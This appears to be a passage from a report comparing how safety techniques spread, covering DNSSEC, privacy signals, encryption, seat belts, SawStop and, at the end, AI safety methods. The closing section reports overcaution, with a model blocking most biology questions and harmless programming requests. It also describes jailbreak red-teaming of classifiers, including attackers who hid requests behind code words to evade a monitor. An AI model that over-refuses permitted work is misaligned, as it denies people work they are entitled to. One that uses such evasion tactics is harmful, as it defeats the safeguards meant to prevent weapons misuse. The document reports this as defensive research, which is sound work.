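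Email providers could have handled the keys for their users, but they had reasons not to. *SoK: Securing Email* (2018) explains that webmail companies store messages on their own servers and need readable text for features such as search. According to the same review, S/MIME, a rival email encryption standard, did spread among companies protecting intellectual property and governments that had to follow regulations. S/MIME relies more on central authorities to vouch for keys, and many email programs support it without extra software. These organisations therefore had both an easier system and a stronger motive, so we can't tell from their experience which mattered more.

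### DNSSEC: signatures that few computers check

Without DNSSEC, an attacker who slips a false entry into the internet's address directory, the DNS, can send visitors to the wrong server. Its signatures expose the forgery like this:

1. The owner of example.com signs its DNS records with a private key and publishes the matching public key.
2. The registry that runs .com publishes a signed fingerprint of that public key, called a DS record.
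3. The root of the directory vouches for .com's key in the same way. Computers that check signatures already have the root's key.
4. When someone visits the site, a resolver (a server that looks up addresses, usually for an internet provider's customers) checks this chain. If a signature is wrong, it returns an error instead of the address.

*A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution* (2025) notes that this does not protect the connection between the resolver and the user's device.

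APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that in 2025, after about 20 years of promotion, 7% of domains had a complete chain of signatures and 36% of users had resolvers that checked them. A resolver counts as checking if it rejects a badly signed name, as APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) explains. Site owners and providers each have little reason to act first, because signing protects only about a third of a site's potential visitors and checking protects a provider's customers on only about one domain in 14.

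Popular sites are more likely to use DNSSEC signatures. In December 2025, Whisper Security found them on 4.7% of 209 million domains with generic endings such as .com, but on 12.6% of those among the million most popular sites. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 10.36% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver in September 2026 were for signed domains, but only 0.54% were validated end to end.

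Signing also takes ongoing work. In CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story*, Ramil Mastiyev, an IT manager at Huawei, writes that a domain owner typically has two keys to replace on different schedules. Replacing one of them means updating the DS record through another company, and bad timing can make the site unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. As more providers check signatures, signing becomes more useful, but mistakes also cut off more users.

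Some domain owners set up DNSSEC on their side and still get no protection. *Overcoming DNSSEC Islands of Security* (2025) cites figures showing that more than 1% of .org domains had deployed DNSSEC partially and only 0.31% fully. It blames registrars, the companies that sell domain names, for being slow to pass the necessary records to the registry.

Mastiyev tested 905 domains in twelve sectors for DNSSEC signing in August 2026. Government domains outside the United States had the highest signing rate, at 33.8%, compared with 20.4% for the largest cloud companies and 2.9% for sports brands. He concluded that the burden of maintenance explains low adoption better than a lack of engineering skill or DNSSEC's poor reputation. Barbara Jantzen, who had written about that reputation, replied that reputation was also part of the problem and that she was working on both. Mastiyev chose the sectors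 himself, and signing rates alone can't show why owners left their domains unsigned.

Automation could remove much of the work, as it did for website certificates. Several national registries, including those for Switzerland, Sweden and the Czech Republic, already update DS records automatically. The .com registry, which holds 42% of all domains, needs approval to do so from ICANN, which oversees generic domain endings. This requirement has slowed automation, the easiest remedy, but common guidelines that engineers published in 2026 should help ICANN decide.

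Ozment and Schechter forecast wide use of DNSSEC twenty years ago, but domain owners still haven't widely adopted signing. One possible reason is that HTTPS has reduced the benefit of signing, because browsers already warn visitors when a server can't produce a valid certificate for the site.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Advertising companies follow people from site to site to learn what might interest them. Privacy researchers proposed Do Not Track in 2009 as a simple way to refuse. A browser with the setting on adds the line "DNT: 1" to each request it sends. A website can easily read that line, but obeying it may mean giving up advertising revenue.

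Every major browser adopted Do Not Track, but no law required websites to obey it, according to *SoK: Advances and Open Problems in Web Tracking* (2025). Google added the setting to Chrome but never honoured it in its own tracking, as the Open University's *Do Not Track, Browser Fingerprinting, and the Global Privacy Control* points out. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, tried to get browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates to agree on what the signal should mean. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, left the talks in September 2013, according to the National Law Review.

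The W3C group stopped work on Do Not Track in January 2019. Its final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), reported too little deployment and no sign that more was coming. The specification did not define what a website had to do when it received the signal. It also required general-purpose browsers to leave the setting off until the user chose it, so that the signal would express a deliberate preference. A companion document, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope*, defined what compliance involved, but it also attracted too few adopters.

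California passed a law about Do Not Track signals, but it only required websites to disclose how they responded to them (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026, *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*). A site could comply by announcing that it ignored the signals. Chrome still offered the Do Not Track setting in July 2026.

Global Privacy Control (GPC) works in almost the same way. The browser adds "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request to ask the site not to sell or share the visitor's personal data. But California requires businesses covered by its privacy law to treat the signal as a valid refusal. Zimmeck and colleagues list similar laws in Colorado, Connecticut, New Jersey and Oregon. California settled its first enforcement action over GPC, against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, in 2022, and regulators have since acted against companies including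 Disney.

Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, measured how websites responded to GPC. In late 2025 they visited 7,896 popular sites from computers in California, with and without the signal. Many sites record visitors' choices in a standard advertising-industry format. Among 1,092 sites with the newer version of this format, 47% recorded a refusal when GPC was on. An earlier study had found 15% in April 2024. The rate for the older version was also 47%, but the trend is less clear because earlier estimates ranged from 12.5% to 50%. Those studies sampled different sites, so some of the variation may not reflect real change.

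It is also easier for a site to record an opt-out than to act on it. Aziz and Wilson tested several ways of opting out, including GPC, and counted tracking pixels, tiny images that send another company a record of the visit. Depending on the method, 5% to 7% of sites stopped loading them entirely and another 57% to 64% loaded fewer. Some of the remaining tracking may be legal, because California lets sites share data with contractors that don't use it for their own purposes. The contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell which tracking falls under this exception.

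Browsers limited GPC's reach as well. Sourcepoint's *California mandates Global Privacy Control in all browsers by 2027* reported that few consumers used it, perhaps partly because Chrome, Safari and Edge had chosen not to support it. Sourcepoint sells consent-management software, so it has some view of what visitors choose. A new California law requires every browser to offer such a signal by 1 January 2027 (Mahoney, 2026, *California's Opt Me Out Act*). Technology companies opposed the law because they earn significant revenue from targeted advertising, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Adds Browser Privacy Opt-Out Mandate* (2025). Google began preparing GPC support for Chrome before the deadline, according to Windows Report's *Google Chrome catches up on Global Privacy Control*, which found an entry for it in Google's development plans.

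Do Not Track and GPC are technically so similar that GPC's legal force is the most likely reason for their different results. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) also attributes Do Not Track's failure to its dependence on self-regulation. The comparison is imperfect because GPC is less restrictive and still lets a site collect data for its own use. Compliance is also not yet the norm, as about half of the measured sites appear to follow the law.

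### Instagram's optional encryption

Like WhatsApp, Instagram could encrypt messages without persuading any other company to cooperate. In 2019 Mark Zuckerberg promised to shift Meta's products towards private, encrypted communication. Instagram introduced optional end-to-end encryption for direct messages in 2023, announced in March 2026 that it would withdraw the feature, and did so on 8 May, according to Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back*.

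Information Age reported that a Meta spokesperson said "very few people were opting in" and that anyone who wanted encryption could use WhatsApp. The statement included no figures.

Critics replied that Meta had made low use almost inevitable. The Global Encryption Coalition (2026), whose steering committee includes Mozilla and the Internet Society, pointed out that users had to turn encryption on separately for each chat. Meta had once said it would make encryption the default on Instagram but never did. *Built to fail* (Sifaoui, 2026) adds that the option was available only in selected regions. Low use under these conditions is weak evidence of how many people wanted private messages, but it does make Meta's decision easier to understand. The coalition concedes that running encrypted and unencrypted systems side by side creates engineering difficulties, and Meta may not have thought a rarely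 used option justified them.

Meta was also under sustained pressure from police and child-safety groups, who argue that encryption hides abuse. Sifaoui cites court documents in which Meta staff projected that default encryption could cut the company's reports to the main US centre for missing and exploited children by about 65%. Australia's online safety regulator told Information Age that encryption without suitable safeguards can make child sexual exploitation harder to identify. Fewer reports mean fewer leads for investigators, though not necessarily more abuse.

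The Take It Down Act, a US law on intimate images shared without consent, may have given Meta another reason to drop encryption on Instagram. From 19 May 2026, eleven days after Meta did so, the law required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* (Gioino, 2026), Brian Long, who runs a company that trains organisations to resist scams, says encryption makes the law harder to comply with and stops safety teams from warning people about fraud. TikTok went further and presented its lack of end-to-end encryption as a safety feature.

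Meta may also have had commercial motives. Without encryption it can read Instagram messages again, and Sifaoui notes that Meta disclosed in December 2025 that people's interactions with its AI tools in private conversations may inform advertising. None of this evidence shows which reason was decisive. Instagram was the easiest place for Meta to yield to outside pressure, but that pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Meta kept default encryption on WhatsApp and continued to extend it on Messenger.

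### The evidence on defaults

The clearest evidence that defaults increase use comes from DNSSEC. When the Dutch provider KPN turned on signature checking for its mobile and landline customers, it covered 30% to 40% of the country's internet users at once, according to SIDN's *Half of all Dutch internet users now have DNSSEC-validating resolvers*. The customers didn't have to do anything, and most of them probably never noticed. But KPN could not sign other people's domains, so its customers were protected only on sites whose owners had signed theirs.

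GPC has the same limit, because a browser can send the signal by default but cannot make a website obey it. Some privacy-focused browsers do send it by default, and in 2023 Firefox began sending it automatically in private browsing, though users had to turn it on elsewhere (IAPP's *Mozilla to embed Global Privacy Control in Firefox settings* (2023)).

Defaults may also help a technique last, but this is harder to establish. Sifaoui contrasts Instagram with WhatsApp, where removing default encryption would be technically and politically difficult. Removing an option that few people use draws few complaints. But companies may make a feature the default because they already intend to keep it. WhatsApp's founders wanted encryption, while Meta never carried out its plan for Instagram. An optional feature can also survive, as on Messenger, where Meta eventually began making encryption the default.

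### Missing conditions and competing explanations

| Technique | Conditions in its favour | Conditions it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| PGP | Working software and an open standard | Low effort, value to a lone user, default use, and a gatekeeper or law for most users |
| DNSSEC | Working software, an open standard, and signatures that outsiders can check | Low effort for domain owners, much value to a lone adopter, default signing, and a general requirement to sign |
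| Do Not Track | Browser support, an open standard and low technical cost | Benefit to websites, legal force, default use, and a way to check what sites did with data |
| Instagram's encryption | Meta's experience with encryption, and value without adoption by any other company | A strong benefit to Meta, default use, and a law or gatekeeper requiring it |

All four techniques had working software, and the first three also had an open standard, so neither is enough for success. None of the four was used by default, unlike Signal's protocol in WhatsApp and Let's Encrypt's certificates at many hosting companies. But the organisations that could have changed the defaults often had little to gain, so weak incentives might explain both the missing defaults and the failures.

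Do Not Track has the clearest explanation for why it stalled, because Global Privacy Control (GPC) provides a close comparison. For PGP, the evidence fits two explanations about equally well. Most people found the software too difficult to manage their own keys, and email providers, which were best placed to manage keys for them, were reluctant because they would have had to give up or rebuild useful features. Meta attributes its Instagram decision to low use, while critics attribute it to outside pressure. Either would explain the decision, and both may be true.

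DNSSEC may have spread slowly because signing is too much work or because it brings site owners too little benefit. If ICANN lets .com automate the process, a rapid rise in signing would suggest that the work was the main obstacle, while continued slow growth would suggest that it was the lack of benefit.

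## Physical products: seat belts and table saws

Copying software costs almost nothing, but a manufacturer pays for a safety device in every unit it builds. Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and competing carmakers adopted it. SawStop invented a brake for table saws and came to compete with the toolmakers that turned it down. According to Hackaday (2017), no toolmaker ever licensed the brake.

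### Volvo's three-point belt

In a crash, the car stops before the people in it do. An unbelted driver keeps moving until the steering wheel or windscreen stops them within a few centimetres. A belt ties the driver to the car, so the body slows down over a longer distance while the front of the car crumples. The average force on the body is

F = m·v² / (2·d)

where m is the driver's mass, v the speed and d the stopping distance. For a driver at 50 km/h, stopping over half a metre takes an average force of about 20 times body weight. Stopping over five centimetres takes about 200 times.

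The belt also has to press on parts of the body that can bear the load. Belts in the 1950s ran across the hips or diagonally across the body, and the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* describes them as neither particularly safe nor comfortable. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed a belt that crosses both the pelvis and the ribcage. Its straps meet in a V shape low beside the seat, which keeps the belt in place under load. The earlier Griswold three-point belt had a Y shape and lacked this advantage. BrightVibes, in an account taken from Volvo, calls Bohlin's belt a demonstration of good geometry rather than a cutting-edge innovation. A competitor could therefore copy it without developing any new technology.

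Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in the front seats of two models in 1959. It started with cars for its home market and had front belts in all its cars by 1963, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*. Volvo received a US patent in July 1962 but let other carmakers use the design. Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* explains that Volvo took credit for the belt and sought no royalties. Volvo says it opened the patent immediately, while Lemelson-MIT seems to place the decision around 1963.

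How quickly other carmakers followed is also unclear. Volvo Cars' *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts* claims that virtually every car had the belt "very soon". This Day in Automotive History's *July 10, 1962* says the belt became standard in all production cars at the end of the 1970s, about 20 years after its launch. By then, US law had required belts in new cars for about a decade. The free patent removed one obstacle, but these dates can't show how many carmakers would have fitted the belt without a law.

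Volvo also gave governments evidence to act on. In 1967 Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents reporting that the belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%, though people who chose to wear belts may also have driven more carefully. Lemelson-MIT credits the study with helping to inspire the US requirement for three-point belts in front seats and persuading several other governments to follow. But Congress had already passed the underlying safety law in 1966, so the study could have influenced only the detailed US rules that came later.

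Installing seat belts doesn't protect people who don't wear them. In 1984, New York became the first US state to require people to wear them, 25 years after Volvo introduced Bohlin's design.

### How SawStop stops a blade

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. SawStop's version puts a small electrical signal on the blade. When a finger touches the blade, the body's electrical properties change the signal, and the saw triggers a brake. The brake stops the blade, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table.

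The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tested the system by moving an artificial finger into a spinning blade at one metre per second. The cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). Cuts of up to about 4 millimetres generally heal without complications. SawStop reported more than 7,000 real activations with no severe injuries.

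Each activation uses up a $95 brake cartridge and usually a blade, which costs another $30 to $90. Users have to switch the system off to cut aluminium or very wet wood, because both conduct electricity and can set off the brake.

CPSC estimated that doctors and hospitals in the United States treated 49,176 table-saw blade injuries in 2017, about 9% of them amputations. It estimated the annual cost of these injuries at $3.97 billion, with 69% for pain and suffering and the rest for medical bills and lost work.

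### The failed licensing talks

Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented the brake in 1999 and founded SawStop the next year to sell the technology to toolmakers. CPSC gave the company a safety award in 2001 and asked Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which writes voluntary safety standards, to revise its rules for saws.

*SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (Agee, 2018), a federal appeals court ruling, describes the talks. By mid-2001 Black & Decker, Bosch and Ryobi had all shown interest. Ryobi reached a preliminary agreement by January 2002, but by June all three companies had withdrawn. Because the case never went to trial, the court had to present the facts in the light most favourable to SawStop.

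Hackaday reports that Ryobi would have paid 3% of the wholesale price of each saw with the brake, rising to 8% if the rest of the industry adopted it. Black & Decker offered 1%, according to JD Supra's *SawStop Dismissal Explained*. Pro Remodeler's *SawStop Antitrust Lawsuit Gets Supreme Court Boost* (2016) reports that the toolmakers later argued that SawStop's demands were unreasonable and its technology "commercially unproven". ToolGuyd's *Companies allege SawStop refused to license safety tech* describes another objection, that SawStop based its royalty on the price of the whole saw rather than on the value of the brake.

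But the royalty was probably not the largest cost. Ryobi sold a basic saw for $179 in 2005, and Gass testified that the brake would add less than $150 to a saw's price. 8% of the combined retail price would have been about $26, and the royalty would have been lower because it applied to the wholesale price. CPSC estimated that the extra parts alone would cost $58 to $74 per saw. Toolmakers would also have had to redesign their saws to withstand the force of the brake. Their trade group, the Power Tool Institute, estimated that this would cost each manufacturer between $2 million and $10 million. Gass said SawStop had spent about $700,000 on tooling for its first small saw.

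### The fear of liability

A toolmaker that adopted the brake could also have created a legal problem for its competitors. In the United States, an injured user can sue a manufacturer for failing to use a safer design. Once one company sells saws with a brake, lawyers can use those saws as evidence against the other manufacturers. If no company sells them, the industry can argue that the brake isn't practical.

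Daniel Lanier, representing Black & Decker, discussed these arguments at a meeting of defence lawyers in February 2001. SawStop's vice president, David Fanning, who was there, understood him to be urging the industry to boycott the brake. A former Ryobi engineer later testified that toolmakers had colluded against SawStop through a vote at the Power Tool Institute's 2001 annual meeting. The toolmakers agreed to pool their test data and develop a rival technology, and they announced a joint research venture in 2003. IRE's *After More Than a Decade and Thousands of Disfiguring Injuries* quotes an investigation of court records that found the companies rejected the brake partly because they feared liability for conventional saws.

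SawStop sued in 2014, alleging an illegal boycott. The first judge dismissed the case, partly because Black & Decker had made its licensing offer six to eight months after the supposed conspiracy began. An appeals court revived the boycott claim in 2015 but rejected claims that the companies had corrupted the standard-setting process, according to the South Carolina Law Review's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc., No. 14-1746*. In 2018 the court ruled that SawStop had sued too late, so no court decided whether there had been a boycott.

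Refusing the brake did not fully protect toolmakers from lawsuits. In *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*, Torruella (2011) upheld a $1.5 million award to Carlos Osorio, a flooring worker who injured his hand on the $179 Ryobi saw. The jury considered him 35% at fault but still awarded the full amount. Torruella explained that, under Massachusetts law, a claim does not fail just because nobody was using the safer design at the time. But the award was smaller than the trade group's lowest estimate of what a redesign would cost one manufacturer, so a company could reasonably have decided that risking an occasional defeat in court was cheaper.

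The toolmakers seem to have understood that the first adopter would pressure the rest, so they shared an interest in preventing any company from going first.

### SawStop becomes a competitor

When the talks failed, Gass decided to make the saws himself. *SawStop Revisited* (O'Brien, 2003) reported the launch of his line, and saws with the brake went on sale in the United States in 2004. *Old dogs, new tricks* (Sloane) reports that competitors told him "Safety doesn't sell". By mid-2005 SawStop had sold 1,000 saws at $2,800 each. About two years later it had sold 6,000 and was earning $12 million a year.

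These sales showed that some customers would pay for safety, but they were a very small part of a market in which companies shipped at least 429,000 saws a year. SawStop's prices kept most buyers away. In 2023 its cheapest saw cost $900, while other companies' small saws started at $139.

Once SawStop made saws, it also had more reason to keep competitors from offering similar protection. In 2015 it filed a patent complaint against Bosch, a large incumbent that had finally put this kind of protection into a product. Bosch's saw, the REAXX, used a small explosive charge to drop the blade below the table. In CPSC's tests, the REAXX limited cuts about as well as SawStop's saw did. It also left the blade undamaged, and its $100 cartridge could be used twice. But the US International Trade Commission found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents, and in January 2017 it barred Bosch from importing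 the saw and selling it in the US.

SawStop was within its rights, and it had spent years developing a technology that its competitors had refused to license. But American buyers lost the only alternative from a major toolmaker. Later that year, Tooltechnic Systems (TTS) acquired SawStop and its patents, according to CPSC.

### Twenty-two years of rulemaking

Gass, Fanning and others asked CPSC in April 2003 to require protection against blade injuries. The agency began work on a rule in 2011, proposed one in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The rule would have limited cuts to 3.5 millimetres in a standard test but let manufacturers choose how to meet the limit. Similar requirements had failed in UL votes in 2015 and 2016.

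CPSC compared the cost of injuries with the cost of the rule for three kinds of saw. The cost of the rule includes manufacturing, replacement parts and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw, but not royalties.

| Kind of saw | Injury costs over the life of one saw | Cost of the rule per saw |
|---|---|---|
| Bench saw (small and portable) | $3,503 | $338 to $1,210 |
| Contractor saw | $5,750 | $531 to $1,376 |
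| Cabinet saw (large and stationary) | $12,865 | $576 to $1,276 |

From these figures CPSC calculated a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. That calculation treats the technology as preventing every injury, although CPSC assumes elsewhere that it would eliminate only 90% of injury costs. Using 90% throughout reduces the net benefit to between about $1.1 billion and $2.1 billion.

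Most of this benefit would have gone to people who would otherwise have lost fingers, while every buyer would have paid more for a saw. CPSC expected the cheapest bench saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17% to 50%. It acknowledged that some people might keep using old saws or switch to other tools, which would reduce the benefit if those tools were more dangerous.

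The industry preferred a cheaper measure, an improved blade guard that the voluntary standard had required since 2010. CPSC's evidence on the guard was inconsistent. Its study of 2017 injuries suggested that saws without the new guard were about seven times as risky as saws with it, but emergency departments still treated around 30,000 blade injuries each year from 2010 to 2021. Many users removed the guard to see the blade better or to make certain cuts.

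SawStop's patents made the rule harder to defend. CPSC knew of only three companies that had ever sold saws with this kind of protection in the United States, and one, Bosch, had been forced out. Commenters warned that the rule would create a monopoly. The agency replied that a three-year delay and a performance standard would encourage new designs, but conceded that existing suppliers might have considerable market power for a time.

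CPSC withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, and any future regulation would need a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025). CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings* objects to rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice or reduce competition. Peter Feldman, the acting chairman, also criticised rules that "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors", as CPSC reported. He was speaking about several withdrawn rules, but the description fits TTS, a German company. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’* reports that the Federal Trade Commission had recommended rolling back the proposed standards and that the National Consumers League strongly objected.

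### Licences, liability and law

Volvo's free patent probably helped the belt spread by letting competitors copy the design without paying or depending on a rival, and by letting governments require belts without giving Volvo control over the market. SawStop asked for a law while it still held its patents, so opponents could argue that a safety rule would unfairly benefit one company. An open licence isn't always necessary, since WhatsApp adopted Signal's protocol under a paid agreement. But open licensing seems to matter more when an inventor also wants the government to require its technique.

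Liability can speed or slow the adoption of a safer design. Once several companies use the design, the rest have a reason to follow, because they could be sued for leaving it out. If no company uses it yet, fear of the same lawsuits can make them want to keep it off the market. An inventor may therefore need one early adopter that doesn't mind exposing its competitors to lawsuits, or a law that applies to all of them at once.

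But the two inventions differ in too many ways to show how much the licence mattered. A seat belt adds little to the price of a car, while the brake could double the price of a cheap saw. Toolmakers might have refused the brake even with a free licence, and carmakers might have been willing to pay a small royalty for the belt. Two SawStop patents had expired by late 2023, but the only competing saw with similar protection that CPSC found on sale was a Felder model costing more than $25,000. This is weak evidence of what a free licence would have done, because other patents may still have deterred competitors.

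The two companies also made money differently. Volvo could give its patent away because it made its money from cars, and a reputation for safety could help it sell more of them. SawStop at first had nothing to sell but the technology it wanted others to adopt. If it had given that away, it would have needed another source of income, such as the donations that support Signal or the corporate sponsors that pay for Let's Encrypt.

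## AI safety methods that spread between companies

AI safety methods mostly spread through published papers, so a rival doesn't need a licence of the kind SawStop offered toolmakers. But it needs its own engineers and computing power, because each developer has to apply a method to its own models. Papers usually show where an idea came from, since researchers cite the work they build on. It is harder to establish which methods a company uses in its products. The best public records are system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards. Developers often mention a safeguard in these reports without crediting anyone.

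### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. They wanted to train AI systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Developers now apply the method to language models in four steps:

1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request.
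2. A person chooses the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns two scores into a prediction: P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).
4. Developers train the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that a person would prefer A. The reward model makes the method practical because it can score any number of answers without a person reading them. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did.

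OpenAI did not sell access to a language model until 2020, so it had no market share when it developed the method. People who had worked on the method brought it to Anthropic. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of Christiano's coauthors, left OpenAI to help found the company, and Jan Leike, another coauthor, joined later.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by subject. The most common subject, at 39%, was improving human feedback. Training on human feedback has reached all four stages of adoption. Chatbot users get a model trained on human preferences by default, and developers still use the method nearly a decade after the 2017 paper, although other models now supply some of the feedback.

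### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced one way for models to supply that feedback. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model answers a request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that fits the principles better. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, as they would use people's choices.

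Anthropic used this method to replace human labels for harmful content, and credited Christiano's 2017 paper for the technique it was modifying. It wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and it wanted an assistant that explained its objections instead of evading questions. Written principles also let outsiders see what the developer was aiming for, and let the developer change a principle without collecting a new set of human judgments.

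Other developers quickly adopted AI feedback. Lee and colleagues at Google applied it to summarising text in 2023, according to *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024). DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download and run, cited Anthropic's paper in its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 and said it had used the constitutional AI approach, with the model's own votes as feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls AI feedback a major new trend and reports that early studies found it matched or outperformed human feedback at a much lower cost.

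AI feedback probably spread largely because of its low cost. A developer who adopts it to save money can leave out the part that was meant to reduce harm. For example, a developer can use Anthropic's mechanism to have a model rank summaries by quality, following principles that don't mention safety. WhatsApp similarly adopted Signal's encryption but not its protections for metadata.

### Testing filters for weapons requests

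This kind of training doesn't stop a determined user. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Claude blocked only 14% of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts with its training alone. Anthropic therefore added classifiers, separate AI models that check the main model's inputs and outputs.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers to screen users' requests and Claude's answers. The team wrote a new constitution that separated acceptable subjects, such as high-school chemistry, from prohibited ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model then wrote thousands of example conversations about both. The team translated and rephrased these conversations, rewrote some as jailbreak attempts, and trained the classifiers on the results. One classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the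 answer as Claude wrote it and could stop it partway through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated grader counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high for detail as answers from a model without safeguards. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answers with one strategy. When the standard was full detail instead of half, no submission succeeded on more than five questions.

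But the prototype also refused about 44% of all traffic on Claude's website, which no company could accept in a product. For the next version, the team described many more acceptable subjects, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model. In a test with rules that covered only chemical weapons, this version cut the success rate of the automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The wrongful refusal rate was about 1.74% with rules that covered all four kinds of weapon.

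Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. The system withstood 339 participants for five days before four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Their task was easier than a criminal's would be, because the automated grader showed them when an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out.

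### How the filters became cheaper

Anthropic has used classifiers to protect some of its models since May 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that costs much less to run.

| Version | Added computing cost | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | High | About 44% of all traffic |
| Early 2025, chemical weapons only | 23.7% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
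| January 2026, all four kinds of weapon | About 1% | 0.05% of traffic |

The team first had to deal with attackers who had learned to make Claude use innocent code words, so that its answers looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. A new classifier that read both sides of the conversation cut the rate of serious successful attacks by about half but used 50% more computing power than the previous system.

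The savings came from checking in two stages. A cheap first stage examines everything and passes suspicious conversations to an expensive second stage. If the first stage costs c₁, the second costs c₂ and the share of traffic passed on is f, the average cost is

C = c₁ + f·c₂

In an early two-stage design, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages used 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that. The team then replaced the first stage with a probe, which takes values the main model has already computed while writing its answer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. This takes almost no extra compute. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each word or part of a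 word, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, which reduced the total from 0.43 to about 0.055, or by a factor of eight.

The fall in compute use is well supported, but the fall in refusals is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The older figure came from only 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues found that a previous-generation system refused 0.073% of real traffic, and compared with that figure, the rate fell by about a third.

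The evidence that the new system protects better is promising but limited. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on it. They would have found between three and four at the previous system's rate, so part of the improvement could be luck. The two systems also guarded different models, which may explain some of the difference.

Competitors can use this research without repeating the thousands of hours of testing or the designs that failed, but they can't just install the result, as Messenger's engineers could with Signal's code. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that its probe works on one model and that extending probes to biological weapons would require new training data, policies and tests. Security also limits what developers can share. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their system so that attackers couldn't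 use them, while Signal and Let's Encrypt could publish their code without making it less secure.

### When the cost rose again

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's tests had indicated that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't find elsewhere. A classifier detected biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some users' sessions stopped mid-task and that the excessive blocking became a running joke.

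Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution with expert advice, and retrained the classifier on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that these changes reduced diversions to the weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask about their symptoms or lab results. But questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A separate programme gives verified scientists access to some of Anthropic's other models with looser restrictions.

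Biology was not the only subject affected. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that another new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming.

The 1% figure for computing doesn't include these losses. For a drug company that can't use the best available model in its research, the safety tax is far higher than 1%. The classifiers became cheaper to run, but a more capable model required much wider restrictions, so the total burden on some customers grew. A competitor with an equally capable model could win those customers by blocking less, so low computing costs alone won't persuade it to copy restrictions as broad as Anthropic's.

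### Which rivals use similar filters

Anthropic wrote in its 2026 review of its safety policy that some companies had added bioweapon classifiers similar to its own. It did not name the companies, and it listed this among the ways its policy had encouraged others. The public evidence that other companies use similar classifiers is stronger than the evidence that they adopted them because of Anthropic.

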